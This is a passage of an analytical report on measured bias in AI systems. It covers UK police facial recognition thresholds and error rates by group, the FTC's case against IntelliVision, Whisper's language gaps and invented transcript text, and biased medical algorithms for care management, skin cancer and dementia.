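Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives in the test, and therefore the differences between groups in false positive rates. It also made the software miss more true matches, at rates that varied by group. The software found 97.9% of true matches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A miss usually has little effect on the person in the picture, who is often a suspect, but it can matter a great deal when police are trying to identify missing or dead people. The intermediate threshold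 of 0.85 looks attractive on these figures. Compared with 0.8, it reduced the share of true matches found by 1.6 percentage points and cut the false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2%.

### Whom a false match harms

When police search a database of custody images, a false match puts the people in the database at risk, since any of them may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. It does not directly affect the person in the submitted picture. Most candidates the search returns belong to the same demographic group as that person, so a search for an unknown Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk. In a street check, by contrast, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for the face straight away, so a false match harms the person standing in front of the officer.

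How often each group comes under false suspicion therefore depends on whom police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory estimated the combined effect by weighting its searches to match arrest figures for England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, with nobody's true match in the database, the top candidates broke down as follows:

| Group | Share of searches | Share of false top candidates |
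|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

In the table, white men are still the largest group of false candidates because police search for them most often, but their share is less than half of what it would be if errors fell evenly. Asian men appear almost four times as often as their share of searches would suggest, and Black women about nine times as often. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's own bias does.

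### How far the figures can be trusted

Only 60 of the 401 volunteers were Black women. The laboratory ran several searches for each of them, but searches for the same face tend to succeed or fail together, so the precision of the estimate depends more on the number of people than on the number of searches. The standard error of the 9.9% figure is 2.6 percentage points, which puts the true rate between about 5% and 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for white volunteers, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

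The size of the ratio is less certain. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That matches the results at a threshold of 0.8, where the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%. But the 0.04% rate for all white volunteers has a standard error of 0.04 points, as would be expected if all the errors came from one person. One more white volunteer with similar errors could have halved the ratio. The ratio also changes with the threshold. At 0.7, the rate for Black women is about five times the rate for white women, although the gap widens from about 10 percentage points to 57.

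Real searches are also harder than the test. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage, and the laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, and each additional image is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold, so false matches are probably more common in real searches at the same setting. Black women accounted for only 1% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures, but if they make up the same share of the national database's 19 million images, it holds 190,000 images of them, compared with 30,000 in the test.

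### The higher threshold that police abandoned

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's police forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged the reduction in bias by race, age and sex, but recorded a complaint that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit".

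A higher threshold can make police miss a match and leave a serious crime unsolved. A list of candidates can be useful even if most of them are wrong, provided officers check them properly. But it is unclear how many good leads the higher threshold removed. For every 100 searches, 42 that would previously have returned somebody now returned nobody. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 true matches in every 100. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers' and the change in threshold was similar, most of the lost leads must have been false. But poor pictures give lower scores even for the right person, so the higher threshold may also have removed many true matches. To find out, police would have had to check how many of the lost candidates were the right person.

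Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that false matches waste police time. This second objection seems the better practical one, because it applies even for people who care only about solving crimes.

### What the Home Office told the public

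The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025 with a public summary. According to the summary, at the setting police use, the software was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances". That wording is hard to defend because the laboratory's figures show that the affected groups were women, Black and Asian people, and everyone under 42. Three quarters of the people in the test's custody images were 40 or younger when police photographed them.

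Whether the circumstances were limited depends on the threshold, which the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose to Wilding and Boffey. But according to the summary, the software finds a true match, if there is one, in "over 99%" of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below. If the Home Office took its figure from the same test, police were using a setting at which at least 2.7% of all searches without a true match, and at least 9.9% of those for Black women, returned the wrong person. The circumstances would then include any ordinary search for a young Black woman who was not in the database.

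The summary also gives the rate of true matches as a number but describes the bias only in a phrase. Readers had to open the technical report, which the summary links to, to find the false positive rates.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) the day after publication. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, and called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. By then, police chiefs had known for about 14 months. Wilding and Boffey report earlier signs from Home Office tests in 2022, a year after an update to the database's search software. Those tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false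 positives for women than for men.

### Human review as a safeguard

The government's main reply is that software does not decide whom police investigate. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine every possible match and treat it as intelligence, not evidence. After the laboratory's test, police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these rules. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister Sarah Jones adds that these safeguards existed before the test.

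Human review surely catches many false matches, but there is no good measurement of how many. The laboratory deliberately assessed only the software. Reviewing matches is harder than comparing two random faces, because the software has picked out the closest lookalikes from 19 million images. A reviewer who trusts the software slightly too much will pass on its bias, since more of the false candidates are Black or Asian.

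There is some evidence that facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. POST, the research office that briefs members of Parliament, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the Home Secretary, refers to other alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities. The committee asked how the Home Office keeps track of such arrests and how many there had been.

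CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises a November 2026 report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Police made 291,341 facial recognition searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a match without enough further checks, which safeguards should prevent. Forces did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of the reason. They also kept custody images they should have deleted, which left people exposed to false matches for longer than the rules allow.

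Missing records especially weaken the government's argument. A police force that doesn't record which candidates its operators accepted and rejected cannot work out how often they caught the software's mistakes, or whether they missed more mistakes for some groups than for others.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The laboratory tested it on the same volunteers, again with about 180,000 reference images, and got much better results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the highest score for two different people was 3,051 and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. (The two companies' scores are on different scales.) At any threshold between those values, the algorithm found every true match and returned no false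 ones, whatever the volunteer's sex, ethnicity or age.

Differences reappear outside that range. At a threshold low enough to give an overall false positive rate of 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, though gaps at this setting were not statistically significant. The Cognitec software, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. At a threshold so high that the algorithm missed 5% of true matches, it found 95.3% of those for Black men and 90.2% of those for Black women, a statistically significant difference.

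The perfect score also comes from a small test. If one Black woman in twenty were prone to false matches at the chosen setting, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Blurred pictures and a much larger database could narrow or close the gap between the two sets of scores. The Idemia algorithm is clearly the better of the two, but a test on real police pictures would give stronger evidence of whether its errors fall evenly across groups in practice.

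Much therefore depends on who chooses the threshold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noticed that the minister had said the algorithm "can be used" at settings without significant bias, and asked whether police would have to use those settings. Jones's written answer to a different question six days later indicates that the Home Office issued no guidance on thresholds at the time. Instead, a chief constable set one for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. Better software makes the choice easier but does not settle it, since the same council abandoned the higher threshold in 2024.

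In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational testing of the new software early in 2026. In late March 2026 Jones said it would begin "in the coming months", as part of a £26 million national system, and that the results would inform decisions about wider use. Searches of the national database in the year covered by the inspectorate's figures would therefore still have used the old software. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition.

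### Whether training data caused the bias

The laboratory measured the Cognitec software's outputs but did not examine its training data, so the test cannot show whether the software made more mistakes about Black women because it was trained on too few images of them. POST makes that inference in general terms, explaining that a lack of diversity in training data can produce bias and then giving the 2025 test results as an example.

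The inference is plausible, and the results rule out some alternatives. The laboratory balanced the reference database by sex and ethnicity, so a shortage of some groups there is not the explanation. The photographs alone can't be the cause either, since the Idemia algorithm made no mistakes with the same pictures at a suitable threshold. If the problem were that cameras record dark skin badly, one would expect Black men to have a high false positive rate too, but theirs was 0.4% at a threshold of 0.8.

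When a Black woman was in the database, the software almost always gave her own picture the highest score. But it also gave fairly high scores to other Black women, and a single threshold for everyone turned those scores into false matches. A model trained on few Black women might well behave like this, because its training would rarely have required it to learn the details that distinguish one from another. But the model's design or the way its developers tuned the scores could have a similar effect.

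Later versions don't show whether training data caused the bias either. The software in the national database dates from 2020, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that several upgrades since then had greatly reduced bias. In NIST's tests, the company's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. But Cognitec also replaced the part of the software that locates faces in a picture between those versions, so better data is not necessarily the reason for the drop. To isolate the cause, the company would have to retrain one model on different mixes of faces, as researchers have done with chest X-rays.

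Police can raise the threshold or change the software without knowing the cause, so the cause makes little difference to what they should do now. It matters more to a developer deciding whether to spend money on new photographs or a new design.

### IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias"

The Home Office described a measured bias in vague terms, while IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, California, advertised that its facial recognition software performed with "zero gender or racial bias". IntelliVision also claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and had been trained on millions of faces. The software runs in home security systems and smart home touch panels sold by another company, Nice North America.

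In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a complaint against IntelliVision. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claim to be free of bias, and that its accuracy claim was false or misleading. It also alleged that the company had trained its system on images of about 100,000 people and computer-generated variants of those images. It also challenged the company's claim that nobody could fool the system with a photograph or video. IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

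The difference between millions of images and 100,000 people affects accuracy. Altered copies of a picture, such as ones with different lighting, can help a model recognise the same person under new conditions. But they add little information about how one person's face differs from another's, which the model needs to avoid false matches. Even millions of real faces would not have justified the claim of zero bias, because neither the size of a dataset nor its balance guarantees equal error rates. Testing each group can at best show that any difference is small. The National Physical Laboratory's wording for Idemia is more careful because it limits the finding of no measured differences to a particular test and range of thresholds.

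The evidence in the British case includes detailed error rates for each group but no information about the training data. The FTC's account of IntelliVision describes the training data but gives no error rates, so the software may have been badly biased or hardly biased at all. The FTC alleged that the company did not have the evidence to know how biased it was.

The commissioners voted 5–0 for the complaint and, after receiving no public comments, 5–0 for the final order. As the FTC describes it, the order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fake faces. The company may claim effectiveness or lack of bias only if competent and reliable tests support the claim. Each violation can cost it up to $51,744. These terms restrict what the company may claim, as orders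 in other consumer-protection cases usually do. They don't require it to tell households how often the software mistakes one visitor for another, or whether that happens more often to some groups, so IntelliVision could comply by dropping the word "zero" and publishing no figures.

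## Speech recognition and the Whisper model

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns recorded speech into text, in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the company's paper on the model, lists the hours of training audio in each language and reports error rates in most of them. Developers can download Whisper and build products on it, and some of those products transcribe conversations between doctors and patients.

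### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, which compares the system's transcript with a human one:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose a patient's wife says "he did not take the tablets last night", and the system writes "he did take the tablet late last night". It left out "not", replaced "tablets" with "tablet" and added "late", which makes three errors in eight words, or 37.5%. All three count equally, although losing "not" reverses the meaning and losing the "s" hardly matters. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add any number of words.

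### Hours of audio and errors by language

Whisper's training data consisted of about 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Of this, 65% was English speech, 18% was speech in other languages with English translations, and 17% was speech in other languages with transcripts in the same language. Chinese, German, Spanish, Russian and French made up 58% of that last group. Of the 75 languages with any transcribed audio, 25 had less than ten hours each.

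The error rates below are for the version called large-v2, on recordings of people reading sentences aloud.

| Language | Hours of transcribed audio | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | 4.2% |
| Spanish | 11,100 | 3.0% |
| Ukrainian | 697 | 8.6% |
| Vietnamese | 691 | 10.3% |
| Hebrew | 688 | 27.1% |
| Bulgarian | 86 | 14.6% |
| Welsh | 73 | 33.0% |
| Macedonian | 16 | 16.5% |
| Icelandic | 16 | 38.2% |
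| Swahili | 5.4 | 39.3% |
| Telugu | 4.3 | 99.0% |
| Bengali | 1.3 | 104.1% |

Radford and colleagues plotted each language's error rate against its hours of training audio on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. Along that line, the error rate halves each time the hours increase sixteenfold. Hours statistically account for 83% of the variation in error rates between languages on the logarithmic scale.

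Swahili has 5.4 hours of training audio and an error rate of 39.3%. Doubling the audio should lower the rate to about 33%. Sixteen times as much, or 86 hours, should lower it to about 20%, and reaching 10% would take nearly 1,300 hours. But Bulgarian, which has 86 hours, has an error rate of 14.6%, while Welsh, with slightly less audio, has a rate of 33%.

Whisper did much worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, among other languages, than the amount of training data for each would predict. Radford and colleagues note that these languages have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the data, so the model may learn less about them from other languages' audio. The software that splits text into tokens may also suit them badly, or their transcripts may be worse.

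The relation between a language's hours of training audio and its error rate is only a correlation, since nobody changed the hours for one language while keeping everything else the same. Languages with a lot of captioned audio online probably have other advantages, such as better captions or close relatives in the data. Macedonian's low error rate, for instance, may be partly due to Bulgarian audio.

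Radford and colleagues tested the effect of total data by retraining a medium-sized model on small samples of the dataset. Increasing the data sixteenfold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, cut the average error rate across languages by more than half, from 92.4% to 36.4%. If error halved with each sixteenfold increase, the full 681,070 hours should have brought the rate down to about 19%, but it fell only to 29.2%. The researchers could not tell whether the model needed more training or extra data was becoming less useful. Because the data for every language grew together, the experiment also doesn't show what adding only Swahili data would do.

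The number of hours of training data listed for a language can also be wrong. Whisper's training data supposedly included 9,000 hours of Welsh audio with English translations, more than for French or Spanish, yet Whisper translated Welsh far worse than that amount would suggest. Most of the audio labelled Welsh was English speech that an automatic language detector had misidentified.

### Black and white speakers in 2020

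The published hours do not separate English by accent or dialect, although error rates can also differ widely between them. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They chose 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by speaker age, gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best (27% and 15%) and Apple's worst (45% and 23%). More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

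To find out why, the researchers compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker had said the same words. The error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain the gap. The errors seemed to stem from differences in pronunciation and rhythm, and the researchers named a shortage of audio from Black speakers in the training data as the likely cause. This was a reasonable inference, but they did not examine the companies' training data.

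The study's white speakers came from California and its Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region could explain some of the gap. But error rates rose with the number of African American English features in a clip. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used the fewest such features, error rates were close to those in California.

### Accents, dialects and speech disorders in newer tests

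*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) avoids the regional problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Across systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM, the average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. The gap between white and African American speakers was ten percentage points for Apple and Google, two for Amazon and zero for IBM.

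Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether such gaps close as models grow. They ran 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of English recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent with the most errors, usually a second-language accent. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. With so few systems, slow progress could easily fail to reach statistical significance. There is stronger evidence that some newer systems did worse than older ones. On one set, a 2023 model from Meta had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Developers may overlook such setbacks, since only 12 of the 61 tests in the systems' own technical reports took account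 of accents.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) measured the effects of two features of the dialect separately in 10,036 utterances. Dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly harmed the transcription of that word alone. Omitting the verb, as in "she happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance more. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the extra errors that came with either feature. These results suggest that grammar matters more than the 2020 study implied, although that study also found that language models rated "he a pastor" as much less likely than "he's a pastor".

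Speech disorders can produce larger gaps. Aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, makes it hard to find or produce words. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services, including Whisper, and found average word error rates of 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia. Whisper came third of the six for the mildest type and last for the most severe, so a person with severe aphasia who relied on an overall ranking could choose the wrong product. However, the researchers collected these transcripts in October 2023, and at least one of the companies has since replaced its model.

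### Why Whisper writes sentences that nobody said

Whisper generates a transcript one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a reply, but it predicts each token from the audio as well as the text so far. When somebody speaks clearly, the audio makes one word far more likely than the others. During a pause, the audio provides little information, so the predictions depend mostly on what tends to come next in transcripts. The model may then continue with a plausible sentence, and each invented word makes another more likely. Researchers call this hallucination, a term they also use for a chatbot's false statements.

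OpenAI tried to prevent this by including silent stretches in the training data and teaching the model to output a "no speech" marker for them, but it doesn't always do so. Radford and colleagues also saw a related problem during development. Many online transcripts give speakers' names, so Whisper learned to add names too, and these were plausible but almost always wrong. Further training on transcripts without names stopped this.

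### *Careless Whisper*

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invented text and for which speakers. They used recorded interviews with 437 people, with and without aphasia, who described pictures or retold stories such as Cinderella. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips averaging ten seconds and ran each through OpenAI's service in April and May 2023. When the two Whisper transcripts of a clip differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, the researchers checked them by hand.

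The researchers confirmed inventions in 187 clips, or 1.4%. When one speaker talked about bread and peanut butter, Whisper's first run added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and its second run added one about egg wash. Whisper also added "Thank you for watching!", a common ending for online videos. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people such as their names or health, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader or an official website. The method could not detect a sentence that Whisper invented identically both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

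Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. When the researchers matched the groups by age, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. Pauses probably explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others, and Whisper was more likely to invent text in clips with a larger share of silence. The same risk may apply to very elderly people or to anyone speaking hesitantly in a second language, but the researchers did not test these groups.

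Recordings are usually longer than ten seconds, so a rate of about 1% per clip adds up. If each clip had an independent 1% chance of an invention, the transcript of a ten-minute recording would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one. This is only a rough guide, since Whisper processes long recordings in 30-second pieces. The added risk in longer recordings may help explain why one researcher, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2024), found inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings.

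### Later measurements and fixes

By December 2023, Whisper's transcripts of only 12 of the 187 clips still contained invented text, probably because the model had been updated. Nine of the 12 clips came from speakers with aphasia. Transcripts of the same 187 clips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI contained no invented text. That comparison favours Whisper's rivals, because the researchers had selected the clips on which Whisper failed. But Mei and colleagues later searched a new set of transcripts from six services and again found invented text only in Whisper's. They confirmed 56 cases, 53 of them in clips from people with aphasia.

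A newer version, large-v3, still invented text. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that it wrote text for 40.3% of sounds without any speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on a different set of sounds. Adjusting the model's internal numbers as it ran cut this to 27.3% but made its transcripts of real speech slightly worse. Another modified version, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), invented nothing harmful on the clips from *Careless Whisper*, although it repeated itself on ten of them.

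These fixes help only people whose software includes them. Faults can also pass from one model to another. According to Hugging Face, a site where developers download models, OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of audio with ordinary transcripts and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that other developers have trained their own models on Whisper's output.

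### The model card and medical transcription

OpenAI disclosed most of these weaknesses in Whisper's model card. A copy on the documentation site Mintlify lists invented text, lower accuracy in languages with little training data, and uneven accuracy across accents. It attributes the invented text to the way the model combines predicting the next word with transcribing the sound. Another copy, from the data company Labelbox, mentions higher error rates for speakers of some genders, races and ages. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reports that OpenAI also advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where inaccurate text could seriously affect the outcome.

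For a developer, this was a fairly good notice, though a list of groups without error rates gives little idea of how large the differences are. Medical companies built on Whisper anyway. One of them, Nabla, sells a tool that transcribes consultations. Mei and colleagues, citing the Associated Press, put its use at more than 7 million visits, by over 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems. (Hilke Schellmann, who co-wrote the press investigation, is also an author of *Careless Whisper* and of the study by Mei and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent.)

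Nabla replied that it did not use Whisper as OpenAI had released it. It said that Whisper's limitations were well documented, and that because of them it had spent three years and $5 million building its own model on top of Whisper, using 7,000 hours of medical conversations that it had transcribed and checked by hand. A further reply, Raison and Humeau's *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, reported that the company's model had invented no text when transcribing the 187 clips from *Careless Whisper*.

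Training on medical audio is a sensible response, and the result is some evidence that it worked. But OpenAI's own update had already fixed 175 of those 187 clips, so the test was no longer very demanding. The clips also came from research interviews, while a consultation has more than one speaker and many drug names. A better test would use a random sample of real consultations and report errors separately for patients with different accents and speech disorders.

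Such a test matters because patients may be harder to transcribe than their doctors. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) describes clinicians as typically speaking in long, well-organised statements, while patients often give short, soft and uncertain replies. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared transcripts of Black and white patients talking to nurses at home. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, all four systems tested, including Whisper, did significantly worse for the Black patients.

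OpenAI's warning is addressed to developers, so it reaches these patients only if the developer passes it to the hospital, the hospital to its doctors, and a doctor to the patient. The wording can also become weaker along the way. OpenAI warned against using Whisper in high-risk domains, but *openai-whisper-large*, an entry in Microsoft's catalogue for developers, advises using it there "with caution". A company that modifies the model can argue, as Nabla did, that the original warning no longer describes its product. That may be true, but patients then need a new notice based on tests of the modified product.

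Mei and colleagues showed examples of text that Whisper had made up to people with aphasia who were advising them on the study, and all of these advisers were concerned. Patients are well placed to spot a sentence that nobody said, but only if they see the transcript and know that such sentences are possible. They may be unable to check it against the recording. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the Associated Press that its tool erases the audio for "data safety reasons", according to Slashdot's *Researchers Say AI Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024). This protects patients' privacy, but it leaves them and their doctors with only their memories to check the transcript against.

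## Medical AI and the patients missing from its data

Besides transcription, hospitals use AI to choose patients for extra care, judge whether a mole is cancerous, and predict who will develop dementia. Such a system can fail a group of patients because its training data record the wrong thing about them or include too few of them.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems use an algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex health problems. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors reported that one widely used algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* explains that the algorithm would ideally predict a patient's future need for care, but developers often have it predict the future cost of that care instead.

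Sicker patients generally cost more, which makes the substitution seem reasonable, but cost also depends on whether patients get treatment at all. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to have lower bills than white patients who were just as ill. The algorithm therefore predicted lower costs for them, and the programme treated those predictions as a sign of lower risk.

Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 a year to a patient's bills in group A, but $1,500 in group B, where patients get less treatment. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A patient in group A qualifies with six illnesses, while a patient in group B needs eight. The model can produce this gap without data on which group anyone belongs to, because its data include past bills, and people who received little care one year tend to receive little the next.

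If the developer adds ten times as many records from group B, the model will estimate the $1,500 more precisely, but patients in group B will still need eight illnesses to qualify. If the developer instead trains the model to predict the number of illnesses and sets the threshold at six, patients in both groups will qualify with six.

The real data fit this explanation. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A developer who compared accuracy by race would have found nothing wrong, because the test data had the same misleading label as the training data. The paper's test recommended a different label for these insurance claims based on a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race, so a shortage of Black patients was not the problem.

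*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports Obermeyer and co-authors' finding that Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received additional help, and could have made up 46.5% without the bias. The second figure is an estimate, so a developer who changes the label may not reach it exactly. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and co-authors later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. It also notes that their original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The size of the effect may well differ elsewhere, but the same bias should arise wherever a programme predicts cost and some groups get less care for the same illness.

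A count of illnesses is a better label than cost, but it has a weaker form of the same problem. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so they can look healthier in their records than they are.

### Skin cancer on darker skin

In dermatology, the problem seems more likely to be that the data include too few of some kinds of patients. Researchers often train skin-cancer classifiers on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. The collection doesn't record skin tone, but Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, cite their own earlier estimate that about 5% of the images show darker skin. They trained five image-recognition networks on HAM10000 and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia. They counted skin as lighter if it was type I to III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from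 I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

The most accurate of the five networks, ResNet-50, had the results below. The study reports rates, and the counts follow from them.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 107 | 58 |
| Malignant lesions | 79 | 19 |
| Malignant lesions found | 70 (89%) | 15 (79%) |
| Benign lesions wrongly flagged | 8 of 28 (29%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Flagged lesions that were malignant | 70 of 78 (90%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

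The last row shows the network's precision, which has by far the largest gap. All five networks had precision gaps of 40 to 46 percentage points. In their introduction, Morales-Forero and colleagues take low precision to mean that the networks are more likely to call a cancer benign. This is a mistake, because low precision means that many of a network's alarms are false. Missed cancers lower sensitivity, which is in the third row.

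Most of the precision gap also comes from the mix of cases. In the test images, 74% of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 33% on darker skin. If most lesions are malignant, even a mediocre network will be right about most of the lesions it flags as malignant. If 74% of the lesions on darker skin had been malignant and ResNet-50 had made errors at the same rates, its precision there would have been about 84%, and the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 41.

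The remaining differences are worrying but uncertain. ResNet-50 missed 21% of the cancers on darker skin and 11% of those on lighter skin, but the darker group had only 19 cancers, so the true miss rate there could be anywhere from about 9% to 43%. Four of the five networks found a smaller share of cancers on darker skin, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Two networks raised significantly more false alarms on darker skin. One of them, VGG-16, flagged every benign lesion on darker skin and 89% of those on lighter skin, so it was of little use for either group.

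Some of the errors probably came from the change of country rather than skin tone. ResNet-50 found 99% of the cancers in HAM10000's test images, but only 89% of those on lighter skin in Bogotá.

Morales-Forero and colleagues propose judging representativeness by a model's results. Their measure, predictive representativity, is the model's performance on a group minus its performance on everybody. A model passes if the difference stays within a tolerance that experts set in advance. For ResNet-50 on darker skin, the difference is −0.296 for precision and −0.078 for sensitivity, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the network would fail on precision and pass on sensitivity. The idea is sensible, but anyone who uses it has to choose a performance metric that does not change with the mix of cases.

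HAM10000 also shows the weakness of proportional samples. It has about 20 images of lighter skin for each image of darker skin, close to the ratio of skin-cancer cases that the researchers cite for the population. Melanoma is much rarer in people with darker skin, but those who get it are more likely to die, partly because doctors diagnose it late. A developer who samples proportionally will therefore collect few examples of these cases.

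Morales-Forero and colleagues recommend adding more real images of darker skin. They did not test this by varying the mix of training images, the way researchers have varied the mix of men's and women's chest X-rays. The gain could be small, since the gap barely grew when Ceccon and colleagues removed every image of very dark skin from their training data. The kind of image may matter more than the number, since the HAM10000 dataset lacks types of lesion common on darker skin. Morales-Forero and colleagues warn that adding their Bogotá images to the training data would not make a model reliable in Colombia.

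### Dementia and socioeconomic status

Oversampling is a cheaper remedy than collecting new data. Developers increase a small group's share of the training data by repeating its records or generating artificial ones that resemble them. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, tried generating artificial records for models that predict dementia. The models used five years of health records to predict who would develop dementia in the following year. The data covered 3,041 participants in a Mayo Clinic study of ageing and 19,572 other residents of the same Minnesota county.

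The researchers measured errors with the balanced error rate, the average of the share of dementia cases a model missed and the share of other people it wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 50%. They measured socioeconomic status in three ways. Two were deprivation scores for a person's neighbourhood, one ranked nationally and one within the state. The third, the HOUSES Index, uses four facts about a person's home.

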